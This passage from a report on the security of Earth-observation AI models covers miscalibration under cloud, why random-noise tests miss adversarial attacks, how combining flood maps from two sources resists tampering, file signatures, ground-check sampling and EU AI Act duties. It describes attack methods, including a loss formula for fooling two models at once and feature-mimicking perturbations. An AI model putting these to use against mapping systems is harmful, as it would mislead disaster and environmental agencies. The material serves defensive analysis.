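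Pretraining on satellite images did not help. On two datasets where all the models received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under medium cloud was 0.44 for models pretrained on Earth-observation data and 0.25 for general ones. On clear images the two groups did equally well. The internal features of the Earth-observation models changed less when the image got worse, which may have kept their confidence high. The groups also differed in size and design, so this isn't proven.

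Simple repairs also failed. Rescaling the confidence on clear images left the gap under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.40. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs in the model's features instead of its confidence, as SHRUG-FM partly does. This seems sensible for cloud, but it may be less useful against an attacker. The *GeoThreat* attack makes an altered image's features resemble those of a genuine image of something else, so a check for unusual features might well accept the altered image.

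### Why surviving fog is not enough

Much of the work on "robust" Earth-observation models concerns bad weather and poor images. *REOBench* (2025) tested foundation models on six tasks with twelve kinds of disturbance and found that performance dropped noticeably. It used only high-resolution optical images, not radar or the multispectral images used for many flood and crop maps, and it did not test change detection.

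Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to fix the problem for models that answer questions about images. In *RemoteShield*, they gave a model the same task in a clean version and in versions with simulated cloud or a clumsily worded question, and trained it to prefer answers that were good in all versions. When both the image and the question were disturbed, its question-answering accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 86.7%, while that of GeoChat, an older remote-sensing model, fell from 81.0% to 49.0%.

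The same programs generated the disturbances for training and testing, with the cloud at the same strength. RemoteShield may therefore have learned to handle this particular cloud better than clouds in general. The tests also did not include any adversarial attacks on it.

A noise test measures the average loss over random changes, while an attacker looks for the maximum, which can be much higher. If only one in a million of the permitted changes to an image fools a model, a test with 10,000 random changes has a 99% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker can follow the gradient to one. This is why random noise barely affected the change-detection models described earlier, while attacks made their performance collapse.

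Geospatial foundation models are rarely tested against adversarial attacks. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on these models and found only one model, HyperSIGMA, whose developers reported such tests. Even ordinary scores are hard to compare. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies two papers that gave the same model an IoU of 30.1 and 62.2 for mapping cashew plantations. Details of the test set-up may explain the difference, but when scores vary this much, a published gain of a few points from a defence is weak evidence until someone else reproduces it.

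### When a second source helps

Comparing two sources makes an attack harder only if the attacker has to fool both. Whether the attacker has to depends partly on how the agency combines the sources.

| Rule for two flood maps | To hide a flood, the attacker must fool | To invent a flood, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Report a flood if either map shows one | both | one |
| Report a flood only if both maps show one | one | both |
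| Send disagreements to an analyst | both, or one map and the analyst | both, or one map and the analyst |

An agency that is mainly worried about missing floods should use the first rule and accept more false alarms. The second rule is safer when the result could be a fine or a blocked loan. The third rule protects against both kinds of error as long as the analysts can keep up with the work.

Two models that analyse the same image are the weakest form of this check. The attacker can add up their losses and search for one change that misleads both:

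maximise ℒ₁(f₁(x + δ), y) + ℒ₂(f₂(x + δ), y)

Halmosi and colleagues likewise say that comparing several models or tasks is a useful way to detect attacks, but that one input can mislead all of them at once. Such an attack may still fail more often, because a single change to the input has to serve two purposes within the same size limit. Failure should be more likely if the models come from different developers and share no pretrained parts.

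Comparing images from different dates protects against a forged transmission or an altered file, since the attacker would have to repeat the attack for each date. It protects much less against something on the ground, which may still be there at the next pass. Comparing different sensors is the strongest of the three checks when their data also travel through separate ground stations and archives. If one archive holds both the radar and the optical images, a single break-in may be enough to alter both. The radar model must also be trained on labels that were not made with the optical sensor, unlike the one in the Amazon experiment.

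The best practical example in this field comes from Punjab, where comparing fire counts with burnt area helped to expose the later burning, because only the fire counts depend on when the satellites pass. India's new drones and ground sensors fail for different reasons from either measurement.

### What a signature can prove

With signed records like ESA's, the provider signs a short fingerprint of the file with a secret key, and the user checks it with a public one. The check fails if even one pixel changes by one brightness level, so it catches perturbations too small for any statistical test to detect, provided they were made after the file was signed.

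The protection ends as soon as someone processes the file. Correcting an image's geometry or cutting out a region creates a new file with a new fingerprint, so each step needs its own signature and a record of which file it started from. Software should check these automatically, because an emergency manager looking at a flood map is unlikely to do it. The same precautions make sense for reference maps, training labels and downloaded models, which stay in use much longer than any single image.

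Signatures do not reveal tampering that happened before the data was signed, as with forged downlink data. An air monitor with cotton in its inlet can put a valid signature on a false reading, and a developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned training set. But when every file's signature is valid, investigators can concentrate on the scene, the sensor and the people who had the signing keys.

### How many places to visit

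Only evidence from the ground can expose a staged scene, and it is easy to underestimate how many visits this takes. In the earlier example of a forest map with every clearing erased, 0.5% of places hid a clearing, so an agency would need 598 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would need far fewer if it knew where to look. If 80% of the clearings were near roads, in a tenth of the forest, 4% of the places in that area would hide one, and 74 random visits there would give the same chance. Some visits should still go elsewhere, or people will learn to clear land away from the roads.

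Human review works best when the analyst has information the model lacked, such as an elevation map or river gauge readings. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend showing analysts which signals caused the model to abstain. It would also help to give analysts some maps that the model was sure about, since a successful attack is most likely to be among those.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on the purpose its provider intends, so satellite maps and weather forecasts aren't high-risk in themselves. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, and a few of them relate to the uses discussed here.

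| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls, or setting priorities for sending out rescue services | yes |
| Safety component in running the water, gas, heating or electricity supply | yes |
| Deciding for a public authority who qualifies for essential public assistance | yes, which could include some disaster aid |
| Damage or flood map for general information | not listed |
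| Damage map intended to decide where rescue teams go first | probably |
| Weather forecast, crop map or deforestation alert | not listed as such |
| Satellite check of EU farm payments | probably not, since farm subsidies are unlike the benefits the act gives as examples |
| Drought or crop insurance | not listed; the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance |

The entries with "probably" are interpretations of the text, and courts or regulators may disagree. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment and poses no significant risk. The maker of a damage map might claim this exemption if rescue coordinators make the decision themselves.

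Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders who try to change their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". It doesn't set a perturbation budget, a minimum accuracy under attack or a particular test. A provider could presumably cite a defence like DefenseNet, and any check on whether the tests included an attacker who knew about the defence would have to come from the technical standards and the authorities.

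These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to the purposes in Annex III from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

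### Requirements from space and weather agencies

Space agencies' rules deal mostly with spacecraft and data links. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* generally requires missions to encrypt the commands they send to a spacecraft. This makes it harder to take over a satellite, but it doesn't authenticate the images it sends back, and NASA deliberately leaves some of the links that carry them open. Weather services have detailed quality checks for observations, but they designed them mainly to catch faulty instruments. NIST's work on adversarial machine learning offers terms and guidance but doesn't require anyone to follow it.

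No space or weather agency seems to have published a rule that an AI model must pass an adversarial test before its maps or forecasts go into service. An agency could write such a requirement into its next purchase contract. It could ask for the rate of missed events under attack, with a separate figure for small floods or clearings. It could also require the testers to know the defence and attack the whole chain, including any purifier or abstention rule.
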